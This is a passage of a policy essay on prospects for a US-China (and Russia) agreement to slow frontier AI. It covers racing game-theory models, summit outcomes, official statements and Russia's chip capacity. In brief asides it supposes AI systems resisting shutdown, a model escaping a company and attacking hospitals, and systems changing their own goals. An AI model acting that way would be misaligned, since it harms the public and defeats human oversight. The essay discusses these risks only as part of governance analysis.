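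Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again each round until one of them succeeds. Cooperation becomes easier if normal development brings greater benefits in the meantime and success seems far away, because each country then has more to lose from a breakdown. Neither condition looks promising today. Companies earn more by releasing better models sooner, and many of them expect to succeed within a few years. However, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study, suggests that risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

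*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) contains the model closest to an actual pause. It assumes that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of AI researchers, and that pausing carries none. In this model, two evenly matched enemies who are fairly sure how to build superintelligence each do best to pause if the other does, once a catastrophe is 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. It has to be 8.9 times as bad before either would pause while the other raced. If the two are twice as uncertain, the figures fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because doubt about whether anyone can win makes racing less attractive.

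In this model, the leader is easier to persuade to pause than the laggard. Racing adds little to the chances of a country that will probably win anyway, but it may be the laggard's only hope of winning. For some inputs, the leader pauses and the laggard races on, which is what American officials fear. If the model is right, Beijing would need a stronger reason to stop than Washington would. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which published a call to prohibit superintelligence in 2025, and the model's assumption that a pause removes all risk favors the case for pausing. But anyone can change the inputs, and the conclusion is only that a pause can serve a country's own interest if that country fears catastrophe enough.

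### The case for racing

A country that is well ahead has time to stop and test its models, while one that is level with its rival may feel that it doesn't. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the leader's caution grows in proportion to its lead when the teams know each other's skill. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, adds that a trailing country that is weak or only moderately hostile won't use a risky technology unless it catches up. So a large American lead might keep both the United States and its rival careful.

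Amodei adds that AI's danger depends on how developers train, examine and restrain their models, so the odds of disaster aren't fixed. This is a serious objection to the worked example. If a careful country could race alone at a risk of 10 percent instead of 25, it would prefer racing to mutual delay until D reached 670.

But the American lead is far shorter than the years of work that Lifland thinks safety requires. Emery-Xu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a wider gap between rivals lowers the risk if they are friendly but raises it if they are hostile. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that people playing a simplified AI race turned to unsafe development when they fell behind. Their general appetite for risk, measured separately, didn't predict who would do so. Players in a laboratory aren't governments, but the result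 gives some reason to doubt that a country that was behind would wait patiently.

A lead is also hard to protect. Choussat and Khoja (2026) argue in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* that if a country raced at full speed, its secrets would soon leak to its rival through spies, hackers and staff who change jobs. Each government can also believe that it would win the race and be careful. If both act on that belief, they end up in the mutual race that each was trying to avoid.

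Many supporters of racing worry most about living under the rival's power. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which warned that a one-sided ban would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute pointed out that shortly after the 2025 call for a prohibition, the head of Alibaba announced a plan to build superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment.

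Suppose this fear makes defeat worth −100 instead of 0, so that losing is as bad as winning is good. Delay is then the best reply to delay only when D exceeds 300, up from 100, and the best reply to racing only when D exceeds 400. These figures assume that the delay only postpones the contest and somebody eventually wins it. If a treaty ended the contest and left each country with a secure 50, delay would be the best reply to delay once D exceeded about 63. A country that feared defeat would then have a good reason to keep the treaty, because it could lose only if the race resumed. It would still race if it thought its rival was racing, unless D was above 400. Both governments should therefore care a great deal about what happens after a delay ends.

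Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, then racing to build it risks a great-power war and losing control of the AI, and could undermine democracy even in the winning country. They conclude that the race is a problem of trust, like the stag hunt, and that cooperation is achievable. Their argument about war is strong, since a state that expected permanent defeat might attack first. Their argument about control is weaker, because a government could believe both that AI will be decisive and that its own engineers can control it.

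The LessWrong post quotes two critics who think an agreement would be unstable even between frightened governments. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that a government which took AI seriously enough to fear it would also see that falling months behind could be permanent. He has a good point, because in the worked example, a discovery that doubled the value of victory would also double the catastrophe needed to make delay worthwhile, from 100 to 200. Evidence that AI is powerful would therefore not be enough for a deal unless it also showed that AI was hard to control.

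The other critic, the commentator Hunter Ash, contrasts AI with nuclear weapons. A country can build a nuclear weapon and hold it in reserve, so an attacker has to expect retaliation. Ash argues that a superintelligence would act as soon as somebody built it, leaving the losing side no chance to strike back, and that deterrence therefore fails unless the risk of catastrophe is well above 50 percent. The post replies that a stag hunt doesn't depend on retaliation. If the danger of racing is enough to deter a country, its rival doesn't need to threaten it. I think the reply is right about a stag hunt, but Ash's argument still applies to a prisoner's dilemma, where the other side would have to discover the cheating and respond before the race ended.

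Delay would also postpone the benefits of AI, such as the faster medical research that Amodei, who began his career as a biologist, expected when he went into the field. In the example, if mutual delay deprived each country of benefits worth 10, D would have to exceed 150 instead of 100 before delay was the best reply to delay. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would forgo some useful abilities, but reply that people could keep using existing models. A slowdown of the kind that Choussat and Khoja propose could also let medical AI keep advancing. Delay is still better if the risk of extinction is substantial, because most of the benefits would arrive eventually and extinction is irreversible. But people who would die before a postponed cure arrived would lose its benefit entirely.

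### What one country gains by delaying alone

The MIRI team thinks an American pause would gain six months, though that figure depends on the size of the American lead. MIRI expects the country that caught up to continue as before, so the pause would slow the most careful developers and leave less careful ones ahead.

That may be too pessimistic, since Chinese companies would have no new American models to copy. The economist Li Gan (2026) calculates in *Agreements Have a Clock* that a follower six months behind could need twelve months to catch a leader that had stopped, though some one-sided limits could still raise the risk for the whole world. Even a year is much shorter than the decades MIRI thinks may be necessary.

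A delay by one company achieves far less. At the end of November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimated that this delay of at least six weeks would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 6 percent of its length. That is plausible, since Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research and its competitors have not stopped.

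Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on more capable ones. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) finds this inadequate and compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour while driving toward a hidden precipice. Over the six generations of models he assumes for the sake of argument, the waits would total 84 days.

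A one-sided delay might do more good as a signal. If the two countries are in a stag hunt, each needs some confidence that the other prefers to stop, and an American halt could provide it. Lifland's group asks the United States to pause first in the hope of this effect. A halt that postpones dangerous AI by two or three days is too small a sacrifice to persuade Beijing of much. A halt of several months would be more convincing, but it could use up most of the American lead. And if China's leaders saw the race as a prisoner's dilemma, they would use the time to keep advancing.

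## What Washington and Beijing have said and agreed

As of early December 2026, neither the United States nor China has agreed to slow AI development, and neither has publicly offered to do so if the other would. They have agreed to discuss the risks and to warn each other of serious incidents. According to American officials, they have also agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. None of these promises is a treaty, and both governments could keep all of them without slowing their companies' work on new models.

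| When | What the two governments agreed | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Humans will control nuclear weapons | A shared principle, with no means of checking it |
| May 2026, Beijing | To start an official dialogue on AI | First session in September |
| September 2026, Washington | To hold another session in November | No sign that it took place |
| September 2026, Washington | To create a channel for AI incidents | Announced, but without public rules for using it |
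| November 2026, Shenzhen | Humans will take part in major military decisions | Absent from China's main account of the meeting |
| November 2026, Shenzhen | "Minimum guardrails" for AI | Trump's phrase, which he did not define |

### From Geneva to Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, where they discussed its risks and how the world should govern it. That November, President Joe Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should always control nuclear weapons. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes this as a clear red line for military AI. But neither government had announced any plan to let a machine launch nuclear weapons, so the agreement required them to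 give up little.

After Biden left office, Donald Trump and Xi met in the South Korean city of Busan in 2025, and both governments said they would keep cooperating on AI. In May 2026 the two leaders agreed in Beijing to start an official dialogue. Xiao and colleagues treat this as a resumption of the Geneva talks held two years earlier.

That summer Xi spoke at the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which the Center for American Progress calls Beijing's answer to an American alliance on AI supply chains. Most headlines were about his call for openness, which many took as support for the open-weight models that Chinese companies give away. He also said that AI must be secure and "always under human control", and some experts thought this hinted at restrictions on open-weight models if they proved dangerous.

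Chinese leaders have repeated the phrase about human control ever since, but it's hard to know what they mean by it. The Center for American Progress cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who has found many different Chinese definitions of "loss of control". A government could use "loss of control" to describe a model that resists being shut down, or one that produces text its censors dislike. Only the first problem would be a reason to join an American-led slowdown.

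### The Washington summit

The new dialogue held its first session in September, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. China's commerce ministry announced that the session was part of the eighth round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Using the trade talks was practical because the same officials were already meeting regularly. But it also put AI next to tariffs and farm exports, where either side could demand something in return for a concession on safety.

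Washington's aims for that session were modest. Reuters reported beforehand that it wanted to cooperate on monitoring cyberattacks by AI and had suggested asking American and Chinese companies to "police themselves". The Center for American Progress called self-policing insufficient after the hacking incidents of July. It wanted American officials to brief their Chinese counterparts on the OpenAI incident, take questions, and then ask outright whether China was open to pacing.

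After Xi's visit to Washington from September 23 to 25, each government published its own account of the results. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. Both accounts describe a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the title does not mean that the two governments agreed to discuss machines far more capable than people.

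*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also said both sides had agreed to use Trump's term. Yet the Chinese government wrote "AI" throughout its own version. The name hardly matters, but a treaty on delay would depend on terms that are much harder to define, such as what counts as a frontier model.

The incident channel is the most useful result of the summit. Xiao Qian, one of the Tsinghua essayists, warns that as AI systems become more autonomous, governments may struggle to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack. A quick call could prevent a fatal mistake. But as Berkowitz pointed out, it isn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose. If a model escaped from a Chinese company and began attacking American hospitals, Beijing might not know for days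 whether the cause was a runaway system or a criminal, and its officials would have to decide for themselves when to call.

The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by Fortune, reported no major breakthroughs but quoted a Beijing analyst who saw an effort to make the relationship more durable. That seems fair. Regular contact between officials would help with almost any later agreement, including one on delay, but it doesn't show that either government wants a delay.

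China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, gave a slightly different emphasis in Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), where he says that the leaders agreed to work together to prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI. That phrase covers people who use AI to do harm, but not obviously an AI system that does harm by itself, which is the danger that most proposals for a delay are meant to address.

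### The Shenzhen summit

On November 10, Bessent told an audience in New York that the coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would have been progress, because governments that used similar tests could more easily agree on a result that should make both stop.

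Trump and Xi met on November 19, but neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue that month. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, has one sentence on AI, in which Xi called for coordination against safety risks and for human control. Washington could perhaps count the leaders' conversation as the exchange it had promised by November, but it would be a poor substitute for a meeting of specialists to review test results.

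The main new promise concerned military decisions. The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in them, and he called this one of the major achievements of the trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the promise in two ways, first as covering "any military decisions" that AI makes and then as covering only "major" operations. The broader version would forbid a drone to choose its own target, while the narrower one might require only that a general approve the attack in which the drone took part.

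Xinhua didn't mention this promise, and EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) found no specific safety mechanism in the Chinese foreign ministry's account. Xi may well have agreed, since he had already accepted the same principle for nuclear weapons. But American officials would have no shared text to cite if China later broke the promise.

Trump told NBC that he and Xi had also agreed it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails". On what "minimum" meant, he said "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). This is the only item so far that could someday slow development, because a guardrail might be a limit on training, though it could equally be another hotline. Trump probably doesn't have a limit on training in mind, since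 he told the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting on the same day that he opposed global rules that might control or stifle AI.

The leaders could agree on a text when they wanted one. That day Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, issued a joint declaration, which Xinhua published in full as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). Its four points include a promise of talks on nuclear risks, but none concerns AI.

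Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. According to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, they will probably have to settle the tariff cuts there and decide the future of their trade truce, which expires in January. The report doesn't list AI among the subjects. They could still discuss it, but there is no public sign that either government plans to propose a slowdown.

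### The American position

Bessent has given two reasons for not slowing down. In September he said that America can't pause because China won't, and in November he said that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. The second reason is an argument against any pause that China might use to catch up, and Bessent apparently expects China to try. It isn't quite an argument against a mutual pause itself, which would leave the United States ahead at first.

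Hours before receiving Xi at the White House in September, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is". He added that this was China's position too, and that the Department of Justice was America's guardrail, according to Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026). He has also said he does not want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would hurt American companies, as KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies* reported.

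Treasury Secretary Bessent wants to compare testing methods with China and says the need for shared risk management will grow as AI advances. Trump has agreed to the talks but has repeatedly played down their purpose. Trump's view presumably prevails when the two differ, so Bessent's speeches may make Washington look more willing to cooperate than it is.

Yet the Trump administration has held back American models. In 2026 it used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable, off the market for weeks, and it had OpenAI agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress calls the result a secret licensing system and thinks the change could open the way to diplomacy with China. The restrictions delayed the release of finished models but did not delay the training of new ones. Still, they show that the administration will accept some cost to American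 companies when it sees a danger and makes the rules itself, though it is much less willing to accept limits it would have to negotiate with Beijing.

Some in the American AI industry want more than this. Anthropic said in the summer that the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing". OpenAI's chief scientist has written about coordinating to slow down as needed. In September the heads of OpenAI and xAI both said they agreed with Amodei's call for a slower pace. A delay would restrain these companies, so their support weakens Trump's argument that cooperation would hurt American AI companies. They have an interest in slowing their rivals, but at least some of them are asking for limits on themselves as well.

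Some politicians have also moved ahead of the White House. Members of Congress have demanded hearings on OpenAI's July incident, and an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. A country that already audited its companies would find it easier to accept an agreement that required audits, though neither the hearings nor the law would amount to an offer to China.

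### The Chinese position

Around the beginning of September, the state broadcaster CCTV published a post that many analysts took as China's conditions for the coming talks. Its two principles were that the governments should distinguish a "genuine security threat" from ordinary technological competition, and that the United States should prove that any rules apply equally to its own companies. According to the post, Washington should investigate companies such as Anthropic and open them to outside audits before asking China to restrict its models. The post also raised the possibility of joint testing, and perhaps regulation, of AI abilities that could cause serious harm.

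The United States has done less to meet the demand about its own companies than the Center for American Progress argues. The Center says the demand has mostly been met, citing the Illinois law and investigations of OpenAI by state attorneys general. But the audits won't begin until 2028, and they rest on one state's law. The federal government was still keeping its own framework for testing models secret when the Center wrote, so Chinese officials couldn't judge whether it was fair. The demand itself is reasonable, because any workable agreement would have to bind American companies as firmly as Chinese ones.

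China's foreign ministry was less welcoming of Amodei's September 12 call for a slower pace. Two days later, its spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Guo called for open and inclusive AI development but didn't discuss whether a slowdown would improve safety.

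Wang Yi sounded more cooperative in October, when he told two American visitors that China and the United States had the ability and the responsibility to develop and govern AI together. He proposed discussing "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). But such rules could make AI development safer without delaying it.

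On December 8, a reporter directly asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether China would agree to a coordinated slowdown. Spokesperson Mao Ning neither accepted nor refused. She said governments should judge precisely how much to regulate and promptly improve their measures against loss of control (Zhang, 2026, *中方是否同意协同放缓AI发展步伐？*). She also said China supported detailed discussions of AI safety at the United Nations and similar forums, leading to a framework with broad support.

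Mao answered more gently than Guo had in September, and described loss of control as something to guard against, not as American scaremongering. This may reflect a change of mind, or just a different spokesperson and a more direct question. China may prefer the UN because it has more influence there than in a club of American allies, and because an agreement with broad support would be harder for either power to abandon. But the UN would also suit a government that wanted to avoid a decision, because so many countries would have to agree. China doesn't insist on using the UN for everything, since it accepted a bilateral dialogue and incident channel in September.

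Mao spoke more sharply the next day. Asked about reports that the CIA was helping American AI companies keep their lead, she criticized those who seek "absolute advantage and technological monopoly" and said China would protect its right to development, according to Xinhua's *Relevant parties should join hands to ensure AI development* (2026). Her answer is the clearest guide to what Beijing would reject. An agreement that kept China permanently behind would violate that right to development, and Beijing would see Amodei's version of pacing as such an agreement.

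### Chinese experts on a slowdown

Chinese specialists disagree about the danger, though few seem to want slower research. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) describes how several of them responded at a Hong Kong forum on December 2 to the latest American calls to slow down. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who directs a large state-backed laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI. He opposed restrictions that would hinder development "simply because of one concern or another".

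But Gao would make an exception and restrict systems that can exceed their original design or change their own goals. These are similar to the systems that worry Amodei and MIRI, so he and they disagree partly about whether such systems will arrive soon. If Gao came to believe that the next generation of models could change their own goals, his rule would justify stopping it.

Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the discussion, warned that under rules of this kind, companies might not know in advance when a model would exceed the boundaries they had set. If he is right, regulators couldn't apply Gao's exception in time, because they would identify a dangerous system only after someone had built it. They would have to either stop some safe systems or accept that some dangerous ones would get through.

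Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, objected to letting a few American chief executives set the pace for everyone. He wanted evidence and market forces to decide it, with safety rules like those for civil aviation. Under those rules, new aircraft can't carry passengers until regulators have certified them, however strong the demand, and regulators can ground a whole fleet after a crash. Equally strict rules for AI would delay some models for years, which may be longer than he intended.

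Gao, Gong and Xue are close to the government but don't speak for it. The same is true of the Tsinghua scholars who have held unofficial talks with experts from the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. There have been 14 rounds since October 2019. Xiao Qian writes that many participants on both sides have similar worries, and lists loss of control among the subjects that Chinese and American experts discuss. Her colleague Sun Chenghao would like the two countries to see themselves as "co-risk bearers" as well as competitors. These accounts probably overstate how worried China is, since people who attend such talks for years tend to think the problem is important.

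Even so, neither Xiao nor Sun, both well-connected supporters of cooperation, has yet publicly recommended a slowdown or pause. In June, Xiao proposed better communication about major incidents and joint discussions of safety testing. By November the governments had agreed on an incident channel, and Bessent expected an exchange on testing. The experts may have influenced the officials, or both groups may have chosen the easiest steps.

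### Whether each refusal depends on the other's

Each government may be refusing to slow down only because it expects the other to keep going, in which case inspections and guarantees could change both their minds. Or neither may want a delay on any terms, and then even perfect inspections wouldn't help until one of them came to fear AI more. Bessent's remark about China and the CCTV demand that American companies obey the same rules both fit the first explanation, but either could be an excuse, so they aren't enough to show which explanation is right.

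If Washington's refusal really depended on China's, American officials should want to know whether China would reciprocate. Yet before the new dialogue had held its first session, Bessent declared that the Chinese wouldn't pause. A reporter eventually asked the question, but there is no public sign that American officials have asked China since Bessent's remark, even though Trump and Xi have met twice.

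Trump's reasons are even harder to reconcile with a conditional refusal. He said cooperating with Xi on governing AI would hurt American companies, an objection that would apply even if China kept every promise. He also said China shared his wish to leave AI alone, but Xi was calling for safeguards at the White House that same day, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). For now, the American refusal doesn't seem to depend on what China does. That could change, since Trump moved within two months from leaving AI "exactly where it is" to wanting minimum guardrails, and his administration had already blocked models it thought dangerous.

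The evidence about China is more mixed. Guo's talk of fear-mongering and Gao's defense of development suggest that Beijing wouldn't slow down even if America did. A freeze would also leave China in second place, which gives it a reason to keep racing that America lacks. Even MIRI's draft treaty, which treats the two countries as equals, would let American companies keep running their better models. But Beijing has stated conditions, consistently talked about human control and, when asked, declined to rule out a coordinated slowdown.

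Nobody with the power to deliver an equal and verifiable pause has offered one to China, so China has not had to accept or reject one. Its openness may be sincere, but as long as Trump opposes shared limits, Xi can call for human control and appear more responsible than the Americans without giving anything up. Only a serious American offer would force Beijing to decide whether to accept a pause.

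## Whether Russia has to take part

The United States and China could probably delay frontier AI for a year or two without Russia, which has too few chips to reach the frontier alone in that time. A ten-year delay would be harder to maintain without Russia, because the computing power needed for a dangerous model would keep falling and nobody could safely use force to stop a Russian project.

### What Russia can build

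Russia's leading developers are Sber, a state-controlled bank whose models are called GigaChat, and Yandex, an internet company. Both have far less compute than their American and Chinese rivals. According to Epoch AI, the United States and China have acquired 82 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022, so Russia shares the other 18 percent with Europe, Japan, the Gulf states and the rest of the world.

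Russia publishes little about its chips, and the best figures are old. Yandex's Chervonenkis supercomputer, which dates from 2021, has about 1,600 Nvidia A100 chips, roughly equal in computing power to 500 of the newer H100s. Russian factories can't make such chips, and American export controls forbid their sale to Russia, but some get through. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian drug company had shipped 1,111 high-end Dell servers to Russia in five months. Each server can hold eight AI chips, so together they would hold about 8,900 if full.

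At the chip speed that Scher and colleagues assume, Russia could train a model the size of DeepSeek's R1 fairly easily, but would struggle with one the size of Grok 4:

| Chips, counted as H100s | Example | Time to train a model the size of R1 | Time to train a model the size of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Chervonenkis | 3 months | 32 years |
| 8,900 | The servers in Bloomberg's report | 5 days | 22 months |
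| 64,000 | A large American cluster | 18 hours | 3 months |

These times assume that every chip runs at its theoretical top speed. Real training runs usually take two or three times as long, so the 8,900 chips would need about four or five years to train a model the size of Grok 4, even if one developer had them all. Russia has presumably bought more chips since 2024, but frontier models now take more computing power to train.

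President Vladimir Putin has acknowledged part of the problem. On November 26, 2026, he told AI Journey, a conference that Sber runs in Moscow, that the most advanced models cost more and more and that catching up would take "huge new investments", according to Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026). Vesti.ru's *Путин обозначил барьеры для развития ИИ* reported that he called shortages of electricity, power lines and complex components the bottleneck of the technological race. His remedies include new nuclear power plants, large and small, and, according to Vedomosti's *Путин предложил разработать систему ГЧП для быстрого возведения ЦОДов* (2026), partnerships with private companies to build data centers quickly. These would give Russia buildings and power, but it would still need foreign chips.

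Russia could save a lot of computing by starting from a foreign model. Yandex did this in 2025, when it built one of its main models on the weights of Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. If the United States and China stopped advanced AI research tomorrow, Russian companies could download the best open Chinese model and begin only months behind the frontier. They could then try to improve it with more inference and modest further training.

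It is therefore hard to say how soon Russia could reach today's frontier after the others stopped. If it trained a model from scratch, three years or more seems more likely than the couple of years that Scher and colleagues guess for countries outside an agreement. If the computing needed for a given ability kept falling threefold each year, then after two or three years, 8,900 chips could match a Grok 4-sized training run in three months. But American and Chinese researchers find most of the improvements behind that fall, and they would have stopped looking. Russia could reach the frontier much sooner by starting from a Chinese model, though nobody knows how much sooner.

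### What Russian officials say

Russian officials have repeatedly said that nobody can stop AI. Meduza's *Russian authorities rush out new patriotic lesson for high schoolers* (2024) reports that the education ministry changed its lesson plans in the middle of a term so that pupils could study Putin's remark that "AI is impossible to ban".

Kirill Dmitriev, who heads Russia's sovereign wealth fund, applied the same idea to a slowdown. On September 13, 2026, the day after Amodei called for a slower pace, RT's *Дмитриев назвал невозможным замедление развития ИИ* (2026) quoted him as writing that you can't drive the genie back into the bottle. Dmitriev doesn't set Russia's AI policy, but Putin said much the same on October 1 at the Valdai Club, an annual forum where he speaks on foreign affairs.

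Putin also expressed some worry at Valdai. Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Путин предупредил об опасности цифрового тоталитаризма* (2026) reports him as saying that AI has already made decisions independently, based on its own understanding of what is expedient, in both military and civilian uses. He expected algorithms to take on more and more responsibility. In Life.ru's *«Последнее слово — за человеком»* (2026), he says that AI should remain a tool, that a human must make the final decision, and that it would be very good to work out timely rules for using AI in the interests of all humanity.

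The rules Putin wants concern how people use AI, so these remarks are less contradictory than they look. A country could follow all of those rules while training the largest models it could afford. Putin could probably sign something like Burnham's Manchester Compact without changing his policy, but MIRI's treaty would require him to give up the claim that nobody can stop progress.

At AI Journey he was clearer about what Russia wants. He opposed "excessive prohibitions" and said Russia must set the safety requirements for its own models. He also said Russia must never be in a position where someone "presses a button" and everything stops working. That fear is reasonable in a country that depends on foreign chips. It would also make Russia a difficult member of any agreement under which American and Chinese officials controlled the chip supply and inspected data centers.

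Putin once said that a country with a monopoly on AI would become the "ruler of the world". According to RBC's *Путин пересмотрел свои слова о «властелине мира» в сфере ИИ* (2026), he now says that even the newest models don't guarantee superiority unless people and autonomous systems work well together. He has an obvious reason to say so, since Russia doesn't have the newest models. But if he believes it, he will see less to gain from racing while the United States and China stop.

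In Sputnik's *Russia Concerned About US Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), Russian Deputy Foreign Minister Alexander Alimov objects to Trump's use of the term "super intelligence" for AI, calling it a departure from the principle that humans should keep control of important decisions. He also complains that technology is concentrating in a "narrow circle of states and corporations" and that sanctions are becoming routine. The complaint about the name is weak, since a new name doesn't change who controls a weapon or a data center. The complaint about sanctions is probably closer to what Russia would raise in a negotiation. A US-China agreement that froze the current ranking of countries in AI and kept chips from Russia would be a stronger example of this concentration than any Alimov cites.

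Russia's conduct in Geneva also fits poorly with its talk of human control. Governments have discussed lethal autonomous weapons there since 2014, under a 1980 convention on inhumane weapons. Lenta.ru's *Переговоры по урегулированию ИИ в военной сфере* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that Russia and the United States effectively blocked work on a binding agreement at the session from August 31 to September 4, and had several provisions on human control removed from the text. Vadim Kozyulin, of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told Lenta.ru that the two countries were correcting a document that some experts had filled with ethical principles nobody could turn into treaty obligations.

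Kozyulin has a point about vague language, and a country can have good reasons to want precise rules. But a government that cared most about human control would have proposed tighter wording on it, and by these accounts Russia removed wording instead. The United States did the same, so the episode isn't evidence that Russia is unusually obstructive. It does suggest that Russia's support for human control is weakest where the commitment would bind its own army.

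Putin said after the Shenzhen summit that the three presidents had discussed AI at their three-way meeting, though their declaration doesn't mention it. According to RT's *Путин назвал безопасность главным условием развития ИИ* (2026), he said everyone broadly agreed that certain uses of AI needed watching so that they didn't threaten security. The agreement he described is vague, and it again concerns uses of AI rather than research.

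### How Russia's absence could break an agreement

Russia could matter as a developer if it could build a dangerous model before the delay ended. To do so during a two-year pause, it would need either far more chips than it appears to have or a way to make a downloaded Chinese model dangerous with little further training. The second possibility is more worrying because nobody has established whether it can be done. If modest training and a lot of inference were enough, many other countries could do it too, and the treaty would fail even if Russia joined.

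Over ten years, Russia's shortage of chips would protect the agreement much less. Suppose the computing needed for a given ability halved each year, which is slower than the threefold fall Scher and colleagues use. After ten years, a model equivalent to Grok 4 would take about a thousandth as much computing to train as it does now, and Chervonenkis, a machine from 2021, could train it in about a month. This assumes that somebody keeps finding better methods. MIRI's treaty would forbid its members to look for them, but if Russia stayed out, its scientists would still be free to do so.

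Russia could also matter as a host. A company might move its chips there to escape the rules, or researchers might go to work in a Russian data center. This would break an agreement only if thousands of chips crossed the border without the Americans or Chinese stopping them. That is possible, since smugglers seem to have supplied about a third of China's compute. Plan A expects 1.5 percent of chips to be missed. If all of those went to Russia, which is very unlikely, Russia would have roughly a seventh of the compute that China has now.

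Russia would find it harder to recruit researchers than to obtain chips. Researchers would have to move to a country at war and under heavy sanctions, or work for it secretly from their own countries and risk prison. But a few might be enough if they brought the weights of an unreleased American model. An agreement without Russia would therefore depend heavily on how well American companies protect their weights, which they ought to do anyway.

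Russia, a nuclear power, is also a permanent member of the UN Security Council, so it can veto any resolution that authorizes sanctions or force. This would matter if the agreement relied on the council to punish violations and a third country broke the rules under Russian protection. If the United States or China broke them, Russia's veto would make little difference, because each would use its own veto to protect itself. MIRI's draft avoids relying on the council by letting members act on their own, though other governments might be slower to join sanctions that the council hadn't approved.

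Russia's nuclear weapons are a harder problem, because no sensible government would use MIRI's last resort, a targeted attack, on a data center near Moscow. If Russia built or sheltered a dangerous project, the other members could use only sanctions, sabotage and persuasion. But its nuclear weapons would matter to the agreement only if Russia also succeeded in developing or hosting a project worth attacking.

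Even if Russia had no AI chips, an official who wanted to leave an agreement could say that Russia won't pause, as Bessent has said about China. The claim would be weak for several years, but Congress or the Chinese army might accept it if nobody could inspect Russian data centers and show that they were mostly empty.

### Russia as a founding party

The United States and China could invite Russia to negotiate from the start. This would address Alimov's complaint about a narrow circle, bring in the government best able to obstruct enforcement, and make it harder for either of the others to use Russia as an excuse. The three presidents have shown that they can meet, and in Shenzhen Xi called for their countries to set up "crisis communication and prevention mechanisms" (DeCamp 2026, *Trump, Putin, and Xi Hold Historic Trilateral Summit on APEC Sidelines*).

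Requiring Russia to take part would have serious drawbacks. A third veto on MIRI's council would let Moscow block an urgent decision about advanced AI laboratories, even though it has none. Russia would give up little by delaying research it can't afford, so it could hold out for something it wants more, such as an end to sanctions or better terms in Ukraine. A Kremlin aide cited by DeCamp said the war took up most of Putin's separate meeting with Trump in Shenzhen. Waiting for peace in Ukraine could delay an AI treaty for years.

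The United States and Russia would have trouble trusting each other. The last treaty limiting their nuclear arsenals lapsed in February, after Trump did not respond to Moscow's proposal to extend the limits for a year, according to Dawn's *Xi and Putin unite in criticism of US on nuclear, security issues*.

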